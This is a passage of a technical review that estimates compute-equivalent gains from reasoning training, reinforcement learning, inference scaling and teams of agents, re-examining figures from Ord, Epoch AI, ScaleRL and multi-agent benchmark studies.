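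Developers can also use inference compute now to reduce how much later models need. AI Futures Project describes how developers run their best models with a lot of compute, sometimes taking the most common answer from 1,000 attempts, and then train on the results. A later model may give the same answers with fewer tokens, so a split measured on one pair of models may not hold for later ones.

### Experiments with a known base model

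Researchers can avoid guessing which models to pair by using open models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that Qwen3 lets users switch its thinking on and off, which allows a comparison within one model. This isolates the effect of thinking time but can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) used the same switch to create training data. They had a large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with and without reasoning, then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on each set of answers. The models trained on reasoning answers did better than models of the same size trained on direct answers in 28 of 40 comparisons.

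We can also get compute ratios from the models' scores without fitting a curve. The table compares the 3-billion-parameter model that learned to reason with direct-answer models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. We assume that all the base models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so that compute is proportional to size, and we leave out the much smaller amount of compute used for fine-tuning.

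| Task type | 3B, reasoning | 3B, 7B and 14B, direct | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 64.7% | 52.2%, 56.4%, 66.1% | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| General, multiple choice | 75.6% | 72.0%, 79.1%, 82.3% | 1 to 2.3 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 55.4% | 39.9%, 45.0%, 53.6% | above 4.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 70.9% | 60.3%, 63.9%, 76.2% | 2.3 to 4.7 |

The bound of 4.7 relies on a lead of less than two points, and the typical scoring error is about one point. Most of these ratios are below ten, but the models learned by imitating written reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

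When Boizard and colleagues counted the compute used for fine-tuning and for answering, direct answers were usually as good as reasoning, or better, for a given amount of compute. The reasoning examples used for fine-tuning were 5 to 20 times longer than the direct-answer examples, so on general multiple-choice tasks the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model took five times as much compute to fine-tune as a 7-billion-parameter direct-answer model with similar accuracy. Reasoning models also wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of direct-answer models of the same size. Reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks, in models with at least 7 billion parameters. A second set of teacher and student models gave the same main findings.

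How much reinforcement learning helps depends on the base model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Given the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with more pretraining improved faster and scored higher. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. If this holds for commercial models, a ratio measured on GPT-4o's successors will differ from the original ratio even if the reasoning method stays the same.

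The chess experiments also provide some evidence on what extra inference can do without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt, but it barely changed the share they solved at least once in sixteen attempts, except for the smallest models Shen and colleagues compared. A model without reinforcement learning could therefore match the first-attempt score of its trained counterpart if it made sixteen attempts and something else identified the correct one. For tasks where answers can be checked reliably, giving the baseline as much inference compute as the reasoning model could shrink the compute ratio a lot.

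### Newer estimates

Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI still gives the original ratio as roughly 10 and lists no newer one for reasoning models. Ho writes that there is too little public data on compute after pretraining to establish a trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also found that pretraining loss fell faster in OpenAI's 2026 models, so using a curve fitted to older GPT models as the baseline would now attribute some of the improvement in pretraining to reasoning.

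*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) avoids compute estimates by holding the base model's pretraining loss constant. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on Epoch AI's capability index at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that progress would have continued at about half the pace without better pretraining. The estimate is a rate over time, not a ratio between two models, and it doesn't separate the effects of better training and longer answers. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

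The timing of progress gives weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. nostalgebraist observed in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 but Anthropic's only in late 2025, by a similar factor. This may be because Anthropic expanded its reasoning training later. But too much else changed at both companies for the dates to show how much reasoning contributed.

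The tenfold figure is still a reasonable rough estimate for early reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, provided they can write much longer answers than the baseline. It doesn't show that training alone accounts for a factor of ten, and it isn't an average over all tasks. Ho and Berg looked at every benchmark for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs, and reasoning models did better on about 90% of them, usually by more than five points. On the rest, including guessing where a photograph was taken and possibly creative writing, they did almost no better, which corresponds to a ratio of about one.

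## Exchange rates between reinforcement learning, inference and pretraining

The tenfold estimate applies to the first reasoning models, which had received little reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more of it, and now choose whether to use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. An exchange rate between two of these is the factor by which compute for one must grow to improve performance as much as a given increase in the other.

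If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, the exchange rate depends only on the slopes. Suppose a tenfold increase in one kind of compute adds b₁ points and a tenfold increase in another adds b₂. Then multiplying the first by k raises the score as much as multiplying the second by k^(b₁/b₂).

In the running example, the baseline gains 9 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Suppose all of that compute is pretraining, and that the same model gains 6 points per tenfold increase in inference compute and 3 per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Gaining 18 points then takes 100 times the pretraining, 1,000 times the inference or a million times the reinforcement learning. If the model gained 4 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning instead of 3, it would need about 32,000 times the reinforcement learning instead of a million.

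In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord arrived at the same three factors for OpenAI's models. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord concluded that matching one such step with reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which he considered infeasible.

### Two slopes from one chart

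When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One plotted the score against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. Ord judged that each covered two orders of magnitude. His revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a later copy of the charts with relative numbers on the axes that confirm this.

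On the inference chart, 100 times more compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a mock AIME and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. He notes that other combinations of model and benchmark level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

On the other chart, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to about 66%. Ord called this slope almost exactly half that of the first chart. Raising the score from 20% to 80% would then take either 10,000 times more reinforcement learning or 100 times more inference.

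Ord's own readings give a factor smaller than 10,000. A rise of 33 points over two orders of magnitude is 16.5 points per order. At that rate, 60 points take 3.6 orders, or a factor of about 4,300. A factor of 10,000 requires a slope of 15, which nobody can reliably tell from 16.5 on a small chart. If Ord misread each end of the line by up to two points in opposite directions, the slope could be between 14.5 and 18.5, and the factor between about 1,700 and 14,000.

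### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

Ord tested the rule on a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3. The chart shows scores on another version of AIME over three orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute for o1 and one more for o3. The score rises from about 26% to 88% over the four orders of magnitude, or 15.5 points per order. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,400 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

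This estimate is closer to 10,000 and uses a longer range, but it combines data from two models. If o3 started from a better base model than o1, part of the rise came from pretraining, and the slope for reinforcement learning alone would be shallower. On the other hand, an S-shaped curve flattens above 80%, so the slope in the middle may be steeper than the average.

The second check compares models at different answer lengths. By Ord's rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning should improve performance by about as much as three times as much inference. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and its charts show o3 reaching the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits the rule, but the reading is too imprecise to distinguish a slope ratio of 2, which predicts a 3.2-fold reduction in tokens, from the ratio of 1.8 from the o1 readings,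 which predicts a 3.5-fold reduction.

GPT-5 likewise needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software problems. Ord says this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had received another ten times as much reinforcement learning. He had no figure for how much it received, so this comparison can't test the rule independently.

### How the errors compound

To extend the comparison to pretraining, Ord used a second rate from earlier studies, by which 100 times more training compute is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would have to increase by six orders of magnitude instead of three, or about 1,000,000 times.

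The first slope ratio is now multiplied by three instead of two before it becomes an exponent, so the same reading error changes the result more. The table shows how much more reinforcement learning is equivalent to 100 times more pretraining, for three values of each rate. Every row uses the 30 points per order of magnitude from o1's inference chart.

| Slope for reinforcement learning | If 100× pretraining = 100× inference | If = 225× inference | If = 1,000× inference |
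|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (Ord's rule) | 10,000 | 51,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 15.5 (o3 readings) | 7,400 | 36,000 | 640,000 |
| 16.5 (o1 readings) | 4,300 | 19,000 | 280,000 |

Replacing the rounded slope with Ord's own o1 readings lowers the figure from a million to under 300,000. The choice of the second rate matters even more. All three values for it in the table have some support in the two studies Ord relied on, and combining them with the three slopes gives answers that differ by a factor of about 230.

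### Where the second rate comes from

The figure of 225 comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, which learns entirely by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. A larger search improves play but uses more inference compute.

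On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about 15 times less inference compute. At that rate, a hundredfold increase reduces the inference compute needed by a factor of 15², or 225. Rounding 225 up to 1,000 adds about two thirds of an order of magnitude, and applying the slope ratio then doubles that error.

AlphaZero has no pretraining on human games, so all the training compute in Jones's Hex experiment is reinforcement learning, which makes the experiment an odd source for the value of pretraining. An order of magnitude of this training compute was worth slightly more than an order of magnitude of inference compute, while Ord's o1 readings give about half an order. Jones's result doesn't refute the o1 reading, because self-play in a board game differs greatly from training a language model on mathematics problems.

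Ord's other source, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), repeated and extended the Hex experiment. For weak agents, 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference could replace one order of training. For strong agents, 1.1 orders of inference could replace 1.6 of training. If these rates held, replacing a hundredfold increase in training would take about 1,600 times more inference for weak agents and about 24 times more for strong ones. This is an extrapolation, because search could replace at most 1.6 orders of training. At perfect play, there was no trade-off between training and inference.

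Epoch AI also considered language models, where users can spend more inference on written reasoning or on repeated attempts:

| Type of task | Training saved (orders of magnitude) | Extra inference needed (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Tasks with steps of reasoning or easier parts | about 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Solutions that are cheap to check, with many attempts | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 |

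Ord's figure of 1,000 is the upper end of the middle row's range, which starts at 100. Epoch AI said it could not give precise numbers for the general case because techniques and tasks varied so much. Its estimates also predate o1, and training that makes a model better at using long answers should change the rate.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a more recent check. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders.

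That is almost the same as Jones's 15, but Jones counted operations, and a larger model uses more operations per token. If the models trained with ten times more compute had about 3.2 times as many parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend, they used only about 4.5 times fewer operations to reach the same score.

### Why reinforcement learning has been cheap so far

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning had been an efficient use of compute. It started from almost no compute, so early increases barely raised the training total. In his illustration, a tenfold increase takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. If that gives the same benefit as tripling the length of every answer, a company with many users saves a great deal on inference.

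The saving disappears as reinforcement learning compute approaches pretraining compute. A chart from xAI suggested that the two were about equal for Grok 4 in July 2025. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by about nine.

To illustrate a millionfold increase, Ord imagined replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres of the same size, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. The lower figures in the table imply a far smaller increase, but one that would still be hard to achieve. If reinforcement-learning compute grew fourfold each year, a factor of a million would take ten years and a factor of 4,300 would take six. Although the specific number is uncertain, most of the range therefore supports the qualitative claim that nobody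 could soon match a GPT generation by scaling reinforcement learning alone with the methods used for o1.

### Thin data and better algorithms

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the 10,000 figure came from a small number of points on unlabelled axes, and that outsiders don't know the details that could affect the slopes. The labelled copy of the chart addresses part of this criticism by establishing the width of the axes, but it adds no points or other benchmarks.

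More importantly, the reply argues that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it made up a tiny share of the training budget. Epoch AI expects that better algorithms and more varied training tasks have since improved the slope. It cites an experiment in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over in full.

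If the reinforcement learning slope doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100 and his factor of a million would fall to 1,000. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude required, which is the same as taking the square root of the factor.

Epoch AI also disputes how long the extra inference costs last. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months. Across tasks, the cost of a given level of capability was falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, although heavily compressed models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

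In discussing the essay with readers, Ord had assumed that costs would fall more slowly, by about threefold a year, and doubted that ordinary users would pay more than about ten times what they already paid. At his rate, an answer using a thousand times as much inference would take about six years to become as cheap as today's answers, compared with three to four years at the rate in the reply.

### Does training raise the ceiling?

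Readers also objected that inference curves level off, and that more training can raise the level they reach. This objection would apply even if every slope were exact. One reader argued that GPT-5 is far better than GPT-4 even when both have huge inference budgets. If only GPT-5 can do a task, no amount of inference with GPT-4 can replace the extra training, so an exchange rate measured on easier tasks doesn't apply.

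Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets a model make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and said that most of its benefit came from this. But he argued that developers have to pay for the training and then pay more each time the model is used. He also accepted that his conclusion sounded stronger than he had intended when it described losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence. The revised version softens that line and allows for "another jump or two" from scaling reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times further, while the original allowed for only one jump from a tenfold increase.

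The experimental evidence on ceilings is mixed. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models without reinforcement learning often catch up with models that have had it when both make enough attempts at a problem and one correct answer is sufficient. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 1,024 attempts per problem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). In mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

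On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised the share of problems it solved from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Without that training, the model would need far more than 1,024 attempts to reach 51%, if it could reach that at all. On another benchmark, the same model's 1,024-attempt score rose or fell depending on whether the mathematics training also included coding problems.

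Cheng and colleagues also examined how the Qwen model solved 240 problems. After training, it used an average of 2.7 different strategies per problem, down from 3.2. Yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of its 16 answers to the same problem before training. Those strategies may have been rare before, rather than absent. If so, training can raise the score at a given number of attempts without teaching the model anything entirely new.

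### Fitting a curve to reinforcement learning

The newer recipe in the reply comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to find out whether a short run predicts a longer one. Most experiments trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They fitted a sigmoid:

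score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

For the longest run, fitting the curve to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a predicted ceiling of 64.5%. The run then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the new scores followed the curve closely. With a larger model, a fit to results up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted results up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

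The choice of curve greatly affected the predicted ceiling even here, where the longest run produced about 75 measurements. A power law fitted to the same range predicted a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the results below 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's prediction to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%.

These tests extend the data by a factor of two or three, whereas Ord's chart readings span two to four orders of magnitude and his conclusion extends them to six. The tests also cover only stable training recipes. A run using GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. No smooth curve fitted to its earlier scores would have predicted this.

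### Methods with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques. Some mainly make training faster, and others raise the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe.

The table compares four versions of the finished recipe.

| Version | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
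|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,500 |
| Longer answers during training | 64.5% | 11,300 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,900 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,200 |

Three repeats of the standard version gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, and the researchers treat differences of up to two points as noise. The 3.5-point advantage of longer answers is therefore probably real, although it comes from one run.

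Longer answers made training slower at first. At that stage, the standard version would need less compute to reach the same score, so the ratio of its compute to that of the longer-answer version would be below one. The standard version would never reach 64%, so no ratio would exist at that score. A laboratory that compared the two versions only at 3,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard one, which has the lower ceiling.

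GPU-hours also count the time that chips spend waiting. One of the recipe's main improvements reduces this waiting by sending each update to machines that are still generating answers. This raised efficiency per GPU-hour, but part of the gain would disappear if the researchers counted operations instead. Ord's comparison with pretraining needs a common unit, but OpenAI's charts give only relative compute.

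ScaleRL partly weakens and partly strengthens Ord's argument. It shows that the slope depends on the method, so a rate measured on o1 may not apply to later models. But it also shows that each recipe approaches a ceiling, which a straight line on a logarithmic axis leaves out. Beyond the middle of the curve, further reinforcement learning improves performance less than Ord's constant slope implies.

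### Straight line or sigmoid

Cheng and colleagues compared a straight line with a sigmoid. They trained Qwen on mathematics alone and on mathematics with coding problems, fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, both curves had an average R² above 0.99 and were often almost indistinguishable.

After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on both kinds of problem levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. The researchers could not have known from the fitted range which curve to trust. Predictions were accurate for mathematics benchmarks but less reliable for coding and planning.

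They also offer a theory of why both curves fit. In their model, reinforcement learning mainly shifts probability towards strategies that work. The share of useful strategies changes smoothly, and both a line and a sigmoid closely approximate a small enough part of that change, with an error that grows with the square of that part's size. The theory therefore predicts a good fit over a short range whether or not the curve continues in the same way.

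### When the slope depends on pretraining

A single exchange rate also assumes that the return on reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the base model. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that it does. They trained 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and described the result as

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at the reference point. The slope g also rises, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, with a correlation of 0.84.

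A rate measured on o1 would therefore understate the return for a model with a better base. The researchers fitted a straight line because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling, and they warn that the slopes shrink as models approach a benchmark's maximum score.

The formula predicts how best to divide a fixed training budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The predicted share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting reinforcement learning too early, on a weakly pretrained model, gave little benefit.

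Ord's much less favourable rates lead to a similar division. The slopes in the running example, 9 points for pretraining and 3 for reinforcement learning, imply his figure of a million. If the gains from the two stages add up, the budget is best divided when one more operation adds the same gain in either stage, which happens when compute is split in proportion to the slopes. Reinforcement learning then gets a quarter of the total.

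If a developer keeps that division and increases pretraining and reinforcement learning together, each tenfold increase adds 12 points. An 18-point gain then takes about 32 times more of each, compared with 100 times more pretraining alone or a million times more reinforcement learning alone. The millionfold figure applies only if pretraining cannot grow at all, and Ord assumed that its growth had stalled.

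## Comparing agents and teams of agents

An agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It might run code, search the web or edit a file, then use the result to choose its next step. A scaffold is the program around the model that connects it to tools, stores notes and sometimes divides a task among several copies of the model. A better scaffold can raise scores without further training, but it often does so by using much more inference compute.

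### When the bare model cannot do the task

Davidson and colleagues argue that a ratio of training compute is meaningless for many agents. One agent in their survey combined GPT-4 with laboratory hardware and synthesised several chemicals. A baseline model that only produces text cannot do this, so its score stays at zero however much compute is used to train it. They propose comparing two agent designs with each other instead, but in 2023 they found little data for this.

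Their estimate of about 400 for one agent mixes the two approaches. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, an agent design called LATS scored 71 and an older design called ReAct scored 32. LATS tries several possible next steps, evaluates them and explores the most promising. The 39-point gap is between two agents, but the slope comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answering without a scaffold. There, about ten times the training compute added 15 points, so the estimate is 10^(39/15). If ReAct agents had gained 30 points from the same increase in compute, the estimate would have been 20.

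Both bare models and agents can attempt HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. GPT-3.5 with the agent method LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 had used an estimated ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so matching the gain from LATS would take more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS can try five options at each of eight steps and calls the model twice per option, so running it takes about 80 times as much compute as a single GPT-3.5 answer.

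Whether this is a good trade depends on how many problems the system will solve. Suppose the two models took 2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, both followed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on size, and one answer without LATS takes a thousand tokens. The smaller model with LATS then uses less compute in total until it has solved about 900 million problems. Reporting only the tenfold gain or only the eightyfold increase in compute per answer leaves out half of this calculation.

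### Reading a ratio from two cost curves

When two designs use the same trained model, training compute cancels and the useful comparison is between inference costs. The researcher runs each design at several budgets, plots the scores against the logarithm of cost, and reads both curves backwards from the same score p:

inference-cost ratio at p = (baseline's cost to reach p) / (new design's cost to reach p)

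A ratio above one means the new design is cheaper. If the curves aren't parallel, the ratio depends on p, as it does for training compute.

The running example works for agents too. Suppose a single agent scores 40%, 50% and 58% when it uses 1, 10 and 100 units of tokens per task, and a team scores 70% with 10 units. The ratio in tokens is 200, as before. To convert it to another unit, we multiply by the single agent's cost per token in that unit and divide by the team's:

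- If the team's tokens cost twice as much, the ratio in dollars is 100.
- If the team's calls to the model are a quarter as long, it makes four times as many calls per token, and the ratio in calls is 50.
- If eight agents write at the same time and never wait for each other, the ratio in elapsed time is 1,600.

This conversion assumes that the cost per token is constant along each curve. On long tasks it often rises, because the model has to process a growing record of earlier work.

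*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports dollars, minutes and tool calls for the same runs. The runs used ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks in which an agent gets a working program without its source code and has to write another that behaves the same way. In a team, a lead agent assigns work to other agents, called workers. Most experiments used Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, or Luna, the cheapest. Each score is an average over three runs.

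Two pairs of designs had nearly equal scores, so we can calculate their ratios without fitting a curve:

| Baseline | New design | Scores | Ratio in dollars | Ratio in minutes | Ratio in tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Sol agent, detailed instructions | Sol lead with Luna workers, brief instructions | 57.7 and 57.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Sol team, workers used at every stage | Sol team, workers used only for planning | 63.1 and 63.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

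In the first pair, the team costs 31 cents per task instead of 38, but takes 4.2 minutes instead of 2.5 and makes almost four times as many tool calls. The better design therefore depends on whether money or time matters more. The choice of unit matters much less in the second pair, where both teams use the same model throughout and the cheaper one does less work.

### Gain per added dollar

The Sol teams outscored single Sol agents with the same instructions, but cost three to seven times as much. With workers used at every stage, the team scored 63.1 at $2.29 per task, against 57.7 at $0.38 for one agent. Samway and colleagues did not run a single agent with the team's budget, so nobody can read from their results how much one agent would have to spend to reach 63.1. They calculate a different measure:

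efficiency = (team's score − single agent's score) / (team's cost − single agent's cost)

Efficiency here is the number of points gained per extra $100 spent on the whole benchmark. A Sol team that used workers only for planning gained 5.7 points for an extra $148, an efficiency of 3.8. Using workers at every stage gained 5.4 points for an extra $382, an efficiency of 1.4.

The efficiency rises to 51 when Luna plans for a Sol lead. This team gained 2.4 points for about two extra cents per task, or $4 over the benchmark. Dividing by such a small cost causes the same problem as dividing by an almost flat slope. With one extra cent per task the efficiency would be about 120, and with three it would be about 40. Cheap planners would be a bargain in either case, but the claim that they are 13 times as efficient as Sol planners is unreliable because a one-cent difference would change that figure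 so much.

The paper's two single-agent results are a poor substitute for the missing single-agent curve because the runs had different instructions. One Sol agent scored 52.1 at $0.24 with brief instructions and 57.7 at $0.38 with detailed ones. A log-linear fit through these points reaches 63.1 at about $0.59, a quarter of the full team's cost, but the apparent benefit of extra spending includes the benefit of a better prompt. A line through models trained by different recipes has the same fault.

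The prompt also affects how good a team looks. A Sol team with brief instructions, whose lead kept working while the workers ran, scored 55.9 at $0.91. That was higher than the single agent with brief instructions but lower than the single agent with detailed instructions, which cost less than half as much as the team.

### Converting a gain of 2.7 points

Several agents can also work on one question without using any tools. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Self-consistency is majority voting among a model's answers. In debate, several agents answer, read each other's answers and revise their own. In mixture-of-agents, one layer of agents proposes answers, later layers combine and improve them, and a final agent writes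 the result.

The study covered 34 configurations, costing up to about 20 times as much as a single answer. The cost unit was estimated running time, which included the time chips spend loading the model from memory. These were the best results:

| Method | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents per layer, 4 layers | 71.4% |

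Wunderlich and colleagues conclude that, at comparable budgets, debate scores 1.3 points higher than self-consistency and mixture-of-agents scores 2.7 points higher. We can convert these gains into compute ratios using self-consistency's own improvement of 4.4 points when the number of answers increased tenfold. If the best settings use about the same compute, the ratio is 10^(1.3/4.4), or about 2, for debate and 10^(2.7/4.4), or about 4, for mixture-of-agents.

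The ratio of 4 is extremely uncertain. With 1,000 questions, each score has a 95% margin of error of about three points, which is larger than the gain and not much smaller than the rise used to calculate the slope. If the errors in the three scores were independent, Fieller's interval for the ratio would run from about 0.6 to more than 10¹⁷.

Treating the scores as independent is too pessimistic, because all the methods answered the same questions. If the shared choice of questions accounted for half of the variance in each score, the interval would run from just under 1 to about 960, and if it accounted for three quarters, from 1.3 to about 50. The published averages don't determine this share, but a researcher with the individual answers could calculate it and get a much better interval without collecting more data.

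A smaller mixture-of-agents configuration allows a comparison with self-consistency without estimating a slope. It used three agents in the first layer and one to combine their work, and scored 70.1% with four generated answers. Self-consistency scored 68.7% with ten, so it would need more than 2.5 times as many answers to match mixture-of-agents, if the 1.4-point lead is real. The lower bound on the ratio of running times is smaller than 2.5, because the final agent also has to read the first three answers.

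Luck probably raised each method's best score too. The methods' ranking is more credible than any of these ratios, because mixture-of-agents also did well on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. Extra effort didn't always raise scores, though. A single agent scored lower when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer than when it answered once.

### Budget caps and fair baselines

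A team usually uses more compute than one agent, so comparing it with an agent that stops early mixes the benefit of teamwork with the benefit of a larger budget. In the running example, if the researcher compares the team's 70% at 10 units with a single agent capped at 1 unit, the gap grows from 20.7 to 29.7 points. Dividing that gap by the slope of 9 as if the budgets were equal gives a ratio of about 2,000, which is ten times too high.

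In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation in which a chief agent hires up to eight specialists. They compared the organisation with one agent that could stop whenever it chose, and with another that could not submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the whole organisation. They also ran eight agents that never communicated, then had the same model choose one of the eight results.

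| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate agents | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web-style search) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |

On the proofs, the organisation's 15-point lead almost disappeared when the single agent had to keep working. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, a single agent that used as many tokens as the organisation closed about four fifths of the gap.

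The organisation's remaining advantage is mostly speed. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the organisation and the token-matched single agent scored similarly, but the single agent took about three times as long because it had to write everything in sequence. The ratio is therefore close to 1 in output tokens and about 3 in elapsed time. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the organisation, since selection could not begin until the slowest had finished. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from fixed processing speeds, such as 50 output tokens per second, to exclude delays from busy servers.

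These ratios depend on the model as much as on the scaffold. Two other models, which had not been trained in this organisation, scored lower with it than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Samway and colleagues found similar differences between models given the same tools and prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated when given brief instructions, so its "team" was usually a single agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily but scored no higher, at about twice the cost.

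Giving a single agent and a team the same cap on steps doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount of compute. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) set the same maximum number of total steps for both, but by their measure of overhead, the teams needed 58% to 515% more turns than the single agent, depending on how the teams communicated.

### When another attempt helps

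More attempts improve the baseline only if something can pick out the correct ones. Suppose an agent finds the right answer in 10% of its attempts. With a reliable checker, ten attempts solve the task 65% of the time and fifty attempts 99.5% of the time. If the system instead submits the most common answer, and the agent gives one particular wrong answer in 30% of its attempts, more attempts make failure almost certain.

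Tests are a nearly reliable way to check program code. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, a 300-million-parameter version of the coding system AlphaCode made a million attempts per problem and beat a 9-billion-parameter version that made a thousand. The larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. The system could make use of so many attempts because it discarded programs that failed the example tests in each problem. The smaller model needed roughly 33 times as much inference compute in total, although each of its attempts used much less.

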